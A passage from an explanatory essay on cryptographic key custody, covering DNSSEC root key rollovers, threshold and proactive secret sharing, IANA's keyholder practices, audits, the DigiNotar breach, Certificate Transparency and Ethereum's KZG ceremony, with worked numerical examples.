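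The attacker has to block every genuine list for all 30 days, since a single one would cancel the timer. This would be difficult if the target were a laptop that moves between networks, but a government that controls a country's connections to the rest of the internet could do it.

A corrupted ceremony could have the same effect without any theft. The nine false lists it could produce would together cover 101 days, more than three times the waiting period. If they included an extra key marked as a KSK, a resolver could accept that key, and the attacker could then keep deceiving the resolver even after the last of the nine signatures expired.

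A thief can revoke a stolen key without waiting, because under RFC 5011 a resolver acts on a revocation immediately. A resolver with no trust anchors left treats the root as unsigned. In 2024, KSK-2017 was the only valid root key, so anyone who stole it could have forged a revocation to switch off a resolver's signature checking.

The best defence is a second key that resolvers already trust. IANA plans to publish each new KSK about two years before using it, partly so that it can switch early if it has to. But resolvers accept a signature from either key, so a thief has two targets. KSK-2017 remains a trust anchor until it is revoked, so IANA has to guard it as carefully as before.

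### Signatures from old and new keyholders

The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates safely, makes a single stolen key much less useful. Sigstore uses it for its root keys, with five keyholders and a threshold of three. Each user's software stores a numbered root file that lists the trusted public keys and the threshold. The software accepts version 8 of the file only if enough of the keys listed in version 7 and enough of those listed in version 8 have signed it.

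Suppose the keyholders are A, B, C, D and E, and F, G and H are to replace C, D and E. A and B are in both groups, so their signatures count toward both the old threshold and the new one. With those two signatures, one more from C, D or E meets the old threshold, and one from F, G or H meets the new one. Four people are therefore enough to complete the change.

The old keyholders' signatures give existing users a reason to accept the new file, and the new keyholders' signatures show that enough of them have working keys. Without the new signatures, a group could hand control to people whose devices didn't work and find out only when it next needed them to sign.

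Anyone who steals three old keys, alone or with others, can still take over. They can name three keys of their own and meet both thresholds, and there is no 30-day wait in which someone might notice. The project then has to send users a new root file some other way.

A device that has missed several changes can download each root file in turn and check it against the one before. This lets it catch up after years offline, which RFC 5011 doesn't allow. But it also means that retired keys stay dangerous for longer. An attacker who obtains three keys from version 1 can send a false version 2 to any device that still has version 1, if the attacker controls its connection. An expiry date on the genuine files doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can write a later date in the false file. Keyholders should therefore destroy their old private keys when they leave.

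RFC 5011 has no equivalent threshold. Three Crypto Officers and the staff must cooperate to use the root key, but resolvers receive a single signature. The group that can approve a routine list of keys can also choose the next root key.

### The rollover postponed from 2017

IANA planned to replace the first root key in October 2017. A few months before, Verisign and ICANN began receiving data from a new feature, RFC 8145, through which resolvers report the keys they trust. The data looked bad because some resolvers reported keys that nobody had ever used for the root, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. Wessels and Arends suggest that several resolvers sharing one internet address could explain the contradictions.

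ICANN postponed the change for a year. The organisations used the time to study the signals and to contact operators and software developers who had not added the new key. The switch took place on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN reported only minor problems, according to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*. Wessels and Arends blamed the disruption on poor preparation and found no sign that the update mechanisms had malfunctioned.

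The postponement looks sensible even though the data turned out to be unreliable. There was no known attack on the old key, so using it for another year carried little risk, and some resolvers really did lack the new one. If someone had stolen the old key, ICANN would have had to decide much faster, with the same poor data.

### Two ways to measure readiness

Under RFC 8145, a resolver puts the numbers of its trusted keys into a query to the root servers. A resolver that trusts keys 20326 (KSK-2017) and 38696 (KSK-2024), for example, queries the name `_ta-4f66-9728`, which contains the two numbers in hexadecimal. Root server operators can then count the resolvers that report the new key.

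By July 2026 the figure was above 95%, according to Wessels and Arends. It had jumped 30 days after IANA added KSK-2024 to the root zone, as it should if resolvers were following RFC 5011. But the figure excludes resolvers that don't send these reports, and it gives a resolver on a laptop the same weight as one that serves millions of customers.

The other method, the key sentinel of RFC 8509, sends the answer back to the user instead. A query for a name beginning `root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696` works only if the resolver trusts KSK-2024, and one for a name beginning `root-key-sentinel-not-ta-38696` works only if it doesn't. APNIC puts such names in online advertisements and checks whether people's browsers then request the content. This lets it estimate how many users a change of key might affect without finding their resolvers.

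In April 2026 the sentinel results differed sharply from the root servers' data. Among users whose resolvers checked signatures, only about 17% appeared to have resolvers that trusted KSK-2024. On 20 April APNIC added the second query as a cross-check, which lowered the figure to 12% within days. Another 7% appeared to have resolvers that did not trust the key, and for most of the remaining users the test gave no clear result.

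Huston thinks the problem is that the sentinel uses an error message, SERVFAIL, to mean "no". If a user's first resolver returns SERVFAIL, the user's device asks a second, which may not support the sentinel and may answer the query. Some browsers also stop before they finish all the tests, and resolvers that don't recognise the special names add further noise.

| | RFC 8145 reports | Sentinel queries |
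|---|---|---|
| Who sees the result | Root server operators | Whoever runs the test |
| What it counts | Resolvers, or the addresses they share | Users |
| What it misses | Resolvers that don't report, and the number of people behind each one | Users behind resolvers that don't support it; backup resolvers blur the answer |
| 2026 result for KSK-2024 | Over 95% trusted it in July | 12% clearly trusted it and 7% clearly did not in late April |

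### What happened on 11 October 2026

APNIC Labs also counts the users whose resolvers check DNSSEC signatures. After a key is replaced, this count can show the extent of any damage, because it would fall if resolvers broke and operators responded by turning off DNSSEC checking.

Serious local trouble could occur even if the worldwide count held steady. With around six billion people online, one percentage point is about 60 million people. Someone whose resolver rejects every answer can't load the advertisement that contains the test, so a complete outage might not show up as a loss of validation.

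JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs .jp, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems. Two days after the change, Domain Brief reported no known major disruption, but one administrator had found that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find domains with DNSSEC signatures, and email had piled up.

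To a home user, the failure could look like ordinary website trouble, because some domain names still resolved from cached answers. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) found that Reddit's main domain name resolved but the names for its images did not. His year-old ASUS router had the company's latest firmware for that model, dated 31 August 2026, but it trusted only KSK-2017.

The new key had been in the root zone for 21 months, but the router didn't get its keys from there. It used dnsmasq, a program whose maintainer prefers to have software updates supply root keys. An independent version of ASUS's firmware had added KSK-2024 in February 2026, but ASUS had not added it to the firmware for Niiranen's model. A longer publication period would have helped only if ASUS had used the extra time to add the key.

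Niiranen had DNSSEC checking switched on, but it is off by default in public code derived from ASUS's firmware. That default may have limited the number of people affected. If so, the rollover went smoothly partly because many users had no DNSSEC protection in the first place.

### Retiring the old key

Adding a new key keeps the service running, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the old one. About 3.5% of the resolvers in Wessels and Arends's sample still reported trusting KSK-2010 in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. Huston suspects that operating-system updates may still contain it.

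IANA can't force those resolvers to remove the key, but it can destroy its own copies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules KSK-2017 for deletion on 29 April 2027, after it is revoked in January and removed from the root zone in March. If no one has stolen the key, destroying every copy protects even the resolvers that never process the revocation. IANA plans to generate the next key, KSK-2027, the following day.

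Revoking the old key may have side effects even if the changeover to the new one went smoothly. The changeover in October 2018 was quiet, but after IANA revoked KSK-2010 in January 2019, requests to the root servers for the list of keys rose sharply. The requests fell again when IANA removed the revoked key that March.

Microsoft put off retiring a signing key from 2016, and in 2023 intruders linked to China used it to forge the digital passes that let people into their email accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major hacks, reported in 2024 that the intruders had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

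Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. The company was still replacing this type of key by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an active key was too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it also open business and government accounts. Neither Microsoft nor the Board could establish how the intruders got it.

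The servers that relied on this key were mainly Microsoft's own, so the company could have replaced it far more easily than IANA can replace the root key. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless to the intruders in 2023, no matter how they had obtained it. Microsoft avoided further outages from rotation by keeping the key in use, a security risk that was less visible than the outages. A fixed retirement date helps only if somebody has to explain missing it, or if servers automatically reject the key after that date.

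### Changing the root's algorithm

The first two rollovers each replaced one RSA key with another. The next is meant to change the algorithm too. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) was open for comment from 3 February to 27 April. In October, Domain Brief reported that ICANN would carry out the plan unchanged, generating an ECDSA key in 2027 and phasing out the RSA key in 2029.

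An ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve is 64 bytes, compared with 256 bytes for a signature made with a 2048-bit RSA key. Size matters because many DNS answers travel in a single packet, and Huston advises keeping them under about 1,210 bytes. The smallest standard ML-DSA signature alone is twice that, at 2,420 bytes, so moving the root to post-quantum signatures would take more than a new key.

Relying parties need more for an algorithm change than for an ordinary rollover, because a resolver must have software that can verify the new kind of signature as well as the new key. DNSSEC's rules also require signatures made with every algorithm in a zone's list of keys, so Verisign would have to sign the root zone's data with both algorithms during the changeover.

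The move to ECDSA would also make it harder to share the root key among several organisations, because threshold ECDSA is much more error-prone than the threshold RSA that StJohns proposed. If IANA ever wants its officers to sign from home, that would also be easier with RSA, which it is about to give up.

ICANN chose its plan before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their findings on 5 December. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a root key that uses one would be a poor choice for use after 2029. DNSSEC also supports a 384-bit curve. IANA is not due to generate the key until 30 April 2027. Even after that, it could easily abandon the key, as it did with KSK-2023, provided the key had not yet been published for resolvers to trust.

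## Replacing keyholders and refreshing their shares

A patient thief can defeat a threshold scheme by stealing one share a year. In a 3-of-5 scheme, he would have enough shares to recover the key in the third year. Replacing the key would make the stolen shares useless, but switching to a new root key takes years worldwide, and a new encryption key doesn't protect files he has already copied. The holders can instead keep the same key and replace their shares regularly.

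### New shares for the same secret

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how keyholders can refresh their shares without a dealer and without rebuilding the secret. The secret is the constant term of the curve that defines the shares. Adding two curves adds their constant terms, so if the holders add a random curve whose constant term is zero, their shares change but the secret doesn't.

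The earlier example used the curve 42 + 10x + 3x², modulo 97, to hide the secret 42. To refresh the shares, each of the five holders picks a random curve with no constant term and sends every other holder one point on it. Suppose the five curves add up to 20x + 50x². Each holder adds the numbers meant for her to her share, then erases those numbers and the old share.

| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
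|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 70 | 28 |
| 2 | 74 | 46 | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| 4 | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 89 | 62 |

Holders 1, 3 and 5 use the same coefficients as before:

14 × 28 + 23 × 27 + 61 × 62 = 4795 = 49 × 97 + 42.

Suppose a thief stole holder 1's share before the refresh and the shares of holders 3 and 5 after it. He would be using holder 1's old share, 55, instead of the new one, 28, and would get 32 instead of the secret, 42. Even with two old shares and two new ones, he would learn nothing about the secret, provided he had missed the messages sent during the refresh. The refresh doesn't change the secret, so if 42 is a signing key, the public key stays the same too.

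Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the holders refresh their shares every week, a thief has one week to collect enough of them instead of five years. In the earlier 4-of-7 example, with a 10% annual risk per holder, the chance of misuse reached 55% after seven years. If the holders refresh every year and remove any intruders at the same time, the chance over the same period falls to 1.9%.

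Getting rid of intruders is essential, because an intruder who is still in a holder's machine gets the new share. One who is in two machines during the refresh can also update shares he stole earlier from other holders. Suppose he sees the update values 70 and 25 sent to holders 1 and 3. Because the added curve has no constant term, those two points are enough to work out that it is 20x + 50x². He can then update the share of 70 he stole from holder 5 last month. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a machine compromised during a refresh as compromised in both the period before and the period after.

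The holders also need new keys for their messages to each other, since a thief with an old one could read the messages sent during the next refresh. Each holder announces a new public key, signed with her previous private key. A thief who has that private key can announce a false public key, but the real holder will announce hers too. The two conflicting announcements prove that someone else has her old key, and the group can have her machine cleaned. This method depends on a channel that everyone can read and the thief can't block.

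A dishonest holder could try to sabotage the refresh by using a curve with a constant term of 5, which would turn the secret into 47. Feldman's commitments let the others check that the constant term is zero, and the group settles complaints about false numbers as it does in distributed key generation. The method works as long as fewer than half the holders are corrupt.

### Restoring a lost share

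Refreshing does not restore a lost share, so an attacker who erased one share a year could eventually destroy the secret. Herzberg and colleagues added a way for the other holders to restore a missing share without learning it or revealing their own.

Suppose holder 5 loses her 62. Holders 1, 2 and 3 jointly create a random curve that is zero at position 5, and each adds her point on it to her share. If the curve is 2x² − 3x − 35, they send holder 5 the numbers 89, 87 and 1. She uses interpolation to find the value at position 5 instead of position 0:

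3 × 89 − 8 × 87 + 6 × 1 = −423,

which is 62 modulo 97. The random curve hid the other shares from her but didn't affect the value at her own position. The same calculation for position 6 would give a share to a sixth holder.

Restoring a lost share requires as many other holders as the threshold. Moti Yung, who wrote the paper with three others, was the trustee who lost his key in the cryptologists' election thirty years later. The election used a 3-of-3 threshold, so the two remaining trustees could not have restored his key by this method.

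### Handing the secret to a new group

A refresh protects against stolen shares but not against a corrupt holder, because she gets a new share like everyone else. The group can leave her out of the next refresh, but then it has fewer holders and the same threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, also considered organisations that grow. A simple majority of the United Nations needs far more votes now than it did at its founding, so a key that requires a simple majority would need a higher threshold as members joined.

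In their method, called resharing, a group of old holders large enough to meet the threshold takes part, and each member splits her share among the new holders. Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 are handing over to Ana, Ben and Cleo, who want a threshold of two. Each old holder multiplies her share by her coefficient, which gives 4, 39 and 96. These add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97. Each old holder then hides her product as the constant term of a line, and the three lines are 4 + 30x, 39 + 11x and 96 + 71x.

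| | To Ana (x = 1) | To Ben (x = 2) | To Cleo (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 34 | 64 | 94 |
| From holder 3 | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| From holder 5 | 70 | 44 | 18 |
| New share, modulo 97 | 57 | 72 | 87 |

The new shares lie on the line 42 + 15x, so any two of the three can recover the secret, 42. For example, Ana and Ben can compute 2 × 57 − 72 = 42. Nobody rebuilt the secret during the handover.

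The new members need proof that each old holder split her real share. *Pivot* (2026), which describes this form of resharing for a group of servers, points out that an old server could otherwise hand out consistent numbers that change the secret. With RSA keys, the shares in Desmedt and Jajodia's scheme also get longer at every handover, because the holders don't know the secret modulus needed to shorten them. That would matter for a root key like the present one if its holders changed often.

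The scheme is also more vulnerable to attack during a handover. Under 3-of-5, it should survive two corrupt people in the old group and two in the new one, but together those four could exceed the threshold. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves this by temporarily raising the threshold. During the handover, the new members hold weaker shares, and it would take five of these to rebuild the secret. The members refresh these shares, so that anything stolen from the old group can't be combined with them, and then convert them to ordinary 3-of-5 shares. The old group can keep using the key in the meantime. In a test with 1,001 machines, the procedure took about three minutes.

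### What former holders can still do

Resharing doesn't disable the old shares. The numbers 28, 27 and 62 still give 42, even though Ana, Ben and Cleo are now in charge. If holders 1, 3 and 5 kept copies, they can still use the key, and the new group can't stop them.

Desmedt and Jajodia note that a handover is safe if a blocking coalition of old holders erase their shares, even if the others keep theirs. That requires three people under 5-of-7 but five under 3-of-7, so the low threshold that protects an archive against loss also makes it riskier to replace its keyholders.

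Maram and colleagues require the old group to delete its shares, but no protocol can check that it has done so. An honest holder may not know that her laptop backed up her share automatically. It helps to keep shares on devices that don't release them, because staff can then collect the devices and destroy them in front of witnesses. IANA has a similar rule for the temporary shares it may use when moving a new root key between sites. Staff must keep track of those shares until they are destroyed, and the key can't enter use before then.

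The worst way to replace a holder is to have her pass her share to her successor. If she kept a copy, it stays valid until the group changes its shares. After enough retirements, former holders who never served together could meet the threshold with their copies. If the group refreshes or reshares whenever someone leaves, a kept share works only with other shares from the same period.

Replacing the key is the only remedy that doesn't depend on former holders' honesty, but it can't protect encrypted files they have already copied.

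### Replacing people at the DNS root

Among the root's community representatives, this problem is much smaller for Crypto Officers than for Recovery Key Share Holders. A Crypto Officer leaves with at most a metal key, and IANA also reissued the officers' cards in May 2022 and February 2023. Recovery Key Share Holders keep their shares in their own possession, where IANA has no access to the shares.

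The yearly inventory of these shares mainly guards against loss. IANA's policy requires a recovery procedure for the permanent loss of two of the seven shares, which would leave exactly the five needed. The inventory can't rule out that someone has copied a share. In April 2024, IANA replaced two share holders and reissued the recovery cards.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists four former share holders, one of whom has died. Even if all four old cards still existed and were used together, they would be one short of the threshold, and anyone using them would also need the backups in ICANN's safes. The danger that old cards pose to KSK-2017 should end in April 2027, when IANA plans to delete that key and its related materials.

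IANA replaced five of the original 21 representatives between 2013 and 2017, then nobody for four and a half years, then fourteen people between May 2022 and November 2025. Four of the original group remain, one officer and three share holders.

Robert Seastrom, an officer at the Virginia site from the beginning, expected to serve for about five years and stayed for fifteen. By his account, replacing one person per ceremony made the process slow, and the pandemic and the death of Dan Kaminsky delayed it further. Kaminsky, a security researcher who discovered a serious flaw in the DNS, held a share until he died in 2021. The pandemic can explain only part of the gap, since IANA had already gone more than two years without replacing anyone when the pandemic began.

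In 2014, ICANN consulted the public about how the arrangement was working. A reminder about the consultation said that people disagreed about whether representatives should serve indefinitely or rotate, and asked whether representatives should keep paying their own expenses. Self-funding keeps them financially independent of ICANN, but it limits the role to people who can afford the travel or whose employers will pay. IANA now offers them airfare, accommodation and a stipend.

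IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* says that officers become eligible for mandatory retirement after five years. IANA will retire at most one of these officers per ceremony, usually the one who has served longest. This limit doesn't cover resignations, and IANA replaced two officers at once in November 2022 and again in February 2025. An officer who can't attend at least one ceremony a year may also lose the position. Share holders have no term limit.

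Candidates submit a statement of interest. Successful ones pass a background check and usually wait in a pool of backups, which had twelve members in November 2026. Technical knowledge is no longer the main qualification. IANA looks for integrity, sound judgement and a mix of regions and cultures, and Seastrom said recruitment had moved beyond the original circle of DNS experts. Wider recruitment should make the holders more independent of each other, since people from one small profession tend to share employers, friends and assumptions.

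The seven officers at each site come from seven different countries, and only two of the seven share holders come from the same country. This geographic spread meets the limit worked out earlier for 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 schemes, that no more than two holders should live under the same government.

### Continuity and entrenchment

There is little mathematical reason to replace keyholders slowly. *F3B* (2022) reports resharing tests in which replacing a quarter of a group took about as long as replacing one member or refreshing everyone's shares. IANA says its limit on replacements is meant to reduce disruption and let experienced officers pass on what they know. If all seven officers at a site were new, they would have to learn what a normal ceremony looks like from the staff they are there to watch.

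Gradual replacement gives an attacker time to corrupt the members who remain, a weakness that *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) describes for groups of computers. At the root, an attacker could also use the appointments to gain control. With two ceremonies a year at each site and one officer replaced at each ceremony, someone who controlled the choice of officers could fill three seats at a site, enough to activate the HSM, in about a year. Reissuing credentials wouldn't help, because the new officers would be entitled to receive them.

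IANA makes those choices itself and keeps its discussions of candidates confidential unless both sides agree to disclose them. It also decides when eligible officers have to retire. Three officers at the California site have served since 2010, 2014 and 2015, but none of the four ceremonies in 2026 included a replacement. IANA may have wanted experienced people there during the root key change, and long service can make an officer more willing to question the staff. But an officer who stays only because IANA has not yet retired her has a reason to avoid annoying it.

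Fixed terms would remove that pressure and still preserve experience. If one officer left each site every year, each officer would serve seven years, and a newcomer would always have six colleagues who had done the job before. The public could check the schedule against IANA's list of names and dates.

The same seven-year limit could do harm if IANA applied it to share holders without changing anything else. Had it applied since 2010, there would now be fourteen former share holders instead of four. If they had all kept working copies from the same set of shares, they would have almost three times the number needed to rebuild the recovery key. Whenever a share holder is replaced, IANA should therefore issue new shares to all seven and destroy the old cards in front of witnesses.

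## What audits, witnesses and public records can prove

When IANA shreds an old module, only the people in the room can examine the pieces, so everyone else has to rely on the records. For Ceremony 63, IANA published the planned script, the script as annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, logs from the signing computer and the HSM, and the computer's operating system with its hash. IANA also publishes records of lesser events. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes scripts and video of maintenance on the two safes the day before the ceremony.

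Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* (2025), the internal witness's annotated script is the official log. Participants record any exceptions to the plan, and a viewer can compare the original script with the annotated one and look up any difference in the video. Two people from different roles must review the logs after each ceremony.

A matching hash shows that two copies of the operating system are identical, but not that the software is trustworthy. ICANN therefore publishes the source code and designed the system as a reproducible build, so anyone who compiles the code as instructed should get an identical file. Reviewers can then read the source code instead of reverse-engineering the compiled program.

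Other records stay private. IANA forbids staff to disclose system logs outside the team that works with them without advance approval from its security staff. The files for the 2026 ceremonies include no separate log of who entered the facilities between ceremonies, when a break-in is probably more likely than during one.

### What a SOC 3 report covers

Outsiders rely on auditors to check what they can't see themselves. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists an audit of the root key for every year since 2010. These audits follow SOC 3, a format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a SOC 3 audit, an organisation's managers assert in writing that its controls worked, and an accounting firm gives its opinion of that assertion. The public report contains the conclusion but not the individual tests. SOC 2 reports are more detailed but confidential, and IANA uses them only for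 its other systems.

ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023 covers security, availability and processing integrity (whether the system worked accurately and with authorisation). The auditor found ICANN's assertion fair, but signed the opinion seven and a half months after the year ended. The audit excluded Equinix, the company that houses both facilities and controls the outer layers of access. The report sets the system's boundaries at the start and end of a ceremony. It describes the safes and alarms, but a reader can't tell how thoroughly the auditor's tests covered the months between ceremonies.

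The audited organisation pays for the audit, so even an independent firm has a reason not to upset its client, as with any company's accounts. ICANN requires an accredited firm that is independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor. A clean result isn't automatic, however. ICANN (2024) announced that RSM US, which audited the root key, had found four exceptions in the systems IANA uses for other records.

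IANA (2026) reported the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. That run includes 2020, when a locksmith drilled a safe and staff held a signing ceremony with no Crypto Officers in the room. An auditor tests whether an organisation kept to its stated controls, and ICANN had revised its practice statement before that ceremony. A clean audit therefore doesn't show that the controls were good enough, or that outsiders would have agreed to the revision.

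### Three claims about a key

Someone who calls a ceremony secure may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The participants followed the visible procedure | Witnesses, video, the annotated script and bag numbers | What happened off camera or between ceremonies |
| The device did what it displayed | Published software, code reviews and signatures that anyone can verify | Whether it also did something it didn't display |
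| No other copy of the key exists | Key creation inside an HSM, custody records and destruction certificates | Whether anyone ever made a copy unnoticed |

The evidence that participants followed the procedure is strong. Many people would have to lie together to hide a violation, and IANA broadcasts the ceremony live, so a viewer who saved the original video could expose any later changes to it.

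Outsiders can verify the published signatures with the root's public key, but they can't tell whether the HSM also made other signatures. Its log can't rule this out, because malicious firmware could leave entries out.

The RSA format that the root currently uses allows only one valid signature per message for a given key, so a rogue HSM can't hide information in a signature. An ECDSA signature, however, depends on a nonce that the device chooses. A dishonest manufacturer could program the device to choose nonces by a secret formula, then compute the private key from a single published signature. The signature would verify normally, and outsiders couldn't tell that the nonce wasn't random. ICANN's planned move to ECDSA will therefore remove this protection. Even with RSA, outsiders can't confirm that the HSM created the key properly, because a flawed key can work normally, as those from Infineon's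 flawed chips did.

Nobody can prove that no other copy of a private key exists. A person can prove that she has a key by signing a message that a stranger picks, but she can't prove that she doesn't have it, because someone who has the key can behave exactly like someone who doesn't. Examining the original doesn't help either, because copying a key doesn't change it.

IANA deliberately keeps encrypted backup copies of the root key and sends them between sites by courier. In 2026 it published certificates for the destruction of four old modules, but a certificate is evidence only about the modules listed on it. Nobody has reported a forged root signature, which is mildly reassuring, though a government with a stolen key might save it for a few important targets. When IANA deletes KSK-2017 in April 2027, witnesses will be able to confirm that the known copies are gone. Resolvers will be protected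 against any unknown copy because they will have stopped trusting the key.

### DigiNotar's missing evidence

Certificate authorities also create their root keys at ceremonies, but mostly in private. The CA/Browser Forum, where these companies and browser makers agree on rules, requires an outside auditor to report on whether the authority followed its script. The auditor may attend the ceremony, or the authority may record it on video. The public can often read the auditor's report, but usually can't see the video or the annotated script. The authority then uses the root key to certify other keys, which sign website certificates around the clock with no witnesses.

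In 2011, an intruder took control of everyday operations at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report on the security company Fox-IT's investigation, the intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June and on 1 July reached the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its private keys in an HSM in a secured room, where staff activated them with smartcards. But some servers were automatically signing lists of cancelled certificates, which required the keys to be active. The intruder could therefore use the HSM to sign false certificates without stealing a key.

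Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure it had found them all. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. DigiNotar generally stored the logs on the same servers, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still serve as clues, but their absence couldn't rule out misuse. DigiNotar also had almost no records of when staff had used the smartcards, except for the card for certificates used in shop payments, which had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

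DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed a false certificate for Google's sites. Attackers used this certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, until someone posted it publicly on 28 August. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then withdrew trust from every DigiNotar certificate. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that this effectively put the company's certificate business out of action.

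The root's records would be much harder to falsify, because the internal witness writes on paper, several people watch, and the public gets copies. DigiNotar's investigators had to rely largely on evidence that the intruder could have edited.

### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response to attacks like this one. Major browsers now reject a new public website certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from public certificate logs. An intruder at a certificate authority therefore has to submit a false certificate to the logs, or browsers will reject it. Anyone can search the logs, so Google can find certificates for its own names that it never requested, without relying on the authority's cooperation or honesty.

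A log operator could also be dishonest, so the logs use a tree of hashes. In a log of eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single top hash, which the operator signs. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with the hash of certificate 3 and check whether the result matches the signed top hash. With a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 hashes.

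A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator could still show different logs to different people. People who monitor the logs can catch this by comparing top hashes, and browsers limit the damage by requiring receipts from more than one log.

The system exposes misuse only after it happens, and only if someone is looking. The intruder at DigiNotar issued the first false certificate 49 days before the false Google certificate became public. A log could have cut the delay to about a day, which is still long enough for an attacker to steal many passwords.

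The DNS root's key-signing key (KSK) has no equivalent protection. Resolvers accept any valid KSK signature, even an unpublished one, so a thief could show a forgery to his victims without anyone else seeing it. The KSK normally signs only 36 lists of keys a year, so a public log of them would be tiny. If resolvers required a log receipt with each list, a secret copy of the key would be much less useful. But everyone who runs a resolver would need new software, and somebody would have to keep the log available, since an outage could make the root's answers unusable.

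### When one honest participant is enough

A different kind of ceremony creates a secret that nobody should use. In 2023 the Ethereum blockchain needed public numbers for KZG commitments, a method of checking large amounts of data with little computation. The numbers come from a secret called τ (tau), and anyone who learned τ could produce false proofs. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports that the public made 141,416 contributions to τ over 208 days.

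*Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes the mathematics. In the notation used here, the public numbers are g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on. A new participant picks a random number r, raises the first public number to the power r, the second to r², the third to r³ and so on, and publishes the results. The secret changes from τ to rτ, although she never learned τ.

Suppose τ is 5, with the same small numbers as before (powers of 16 modulo 389). The first two public numbers are 16^5 and 16^25, or 221 and 142. The next participant picks 7 and computes 221^7 and 142^49, which are 330 and 157. These equal 16^35 and 16^(35²), so the secret is now 35. If she deletes the 7, someone who knows the 5 can't find the 35 without computing a discrete logarithm.

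Each participant must also prove that she knows her r, which stops her from replacing the whole sequence with one whose secret she already has. Other checks make sure that the new numbers are successive powers of one secret and that r isn't zero. Anyone can repeat the checks on the published record.

The final secret is the product of everyone's numbers, so it is safe if at least one participant chose a random number, kept it private and deleted it. If each of 100 independent participants had a 90% chance of failing to do so, the chance that all of them failed would be about one in 38,000. A participant who knows that she deleted her own number doesn't have to trust that anyone else did, whereas a Crypto Officer never gets similar assurance about the root key.

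Many of the 141,416 contributions came from the same people using several accounts. This does no harm, since extra contributions can't undo an honest one. But the large number of contributions would have added little protection if everyone had used the same web page and its random numbers had been predictable. The organisers therefore accepted 14 special contributions, which included random data from a satellite, a chemical explosion and a 3D-printed marble machine. Some participants used computers with no network connection and then destroyed them.

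This guarantee doesn't suit a signing key, because somebody has to use the key again. If a single participant in the KZG ceremony deletes her number, nobody can recover τ, which is the purpose of the ceremony. In the cryptologists' 3-of-3 election, one lost key meant that nobody could decrypt the ballots. A group that wants to keep using its key needs enough surviving shares to meet the threshold, and whoever holds that many shares can also misuse the key. The root's managers can reduce that risk with more holders and better choices of holder, but they can't eliminate it while the key remains usable.

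### Is the ceremony theatre?

The Ethereum Foundation (2023) called its ceremony a "coordinated public ritual". BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes* warns that "ritual can imitate control" and that solemn language and restricted rooms may create confidence while the important decisions go unchecked. A fair way to judge a step in a ceremony is by whether a cheat would be more likely than an honest person to fail it.

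Some steps that look theatrical pass this test. In its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017), Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS services, asks anyone handling equipment to wear short sleeves or roll their sleeves up. This makes it harder to swap a smartcard unnoticed, and the video can show whether people complied. Checking the bags' serial numbers and reading out the 32 words for Verisign's file also pass, but only if people make the comparison instead of just nodding along.

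Reading every step aloud is less valuable, though it gives people time to object. Packet Clearing House tells participants to interrupt immediately if they notice a problem. This instruction is most useful when some participants understand the equipment well enough to recognise a problem and don't work for the organisation running the ceremony.

Typing the PIN for one of the root's older smartcards doesn't prove that the person typing is an officer, because the PIN is published and an impostor could type it too. Filming the destruction of an HSM shows that staff destroyed that device, but viewers would be wrong to take it as proof that no other copy of the key exists.

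The root ceremony seems to provide substantial evidence, because most of its steps could expose a mistake or a fraud. Its weakness is that it focuses attention on the afternoon of the ceremony, when an attacker would do better to tamper with the HSM before it reaches the room or enter the facility between ceremonies. IANA could strengthen the evidence by publishing a summary of every entry to the safe room, with dates and the number of people, and having the auditor confirm that the list is complete.

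## Shared custody of AI model weights

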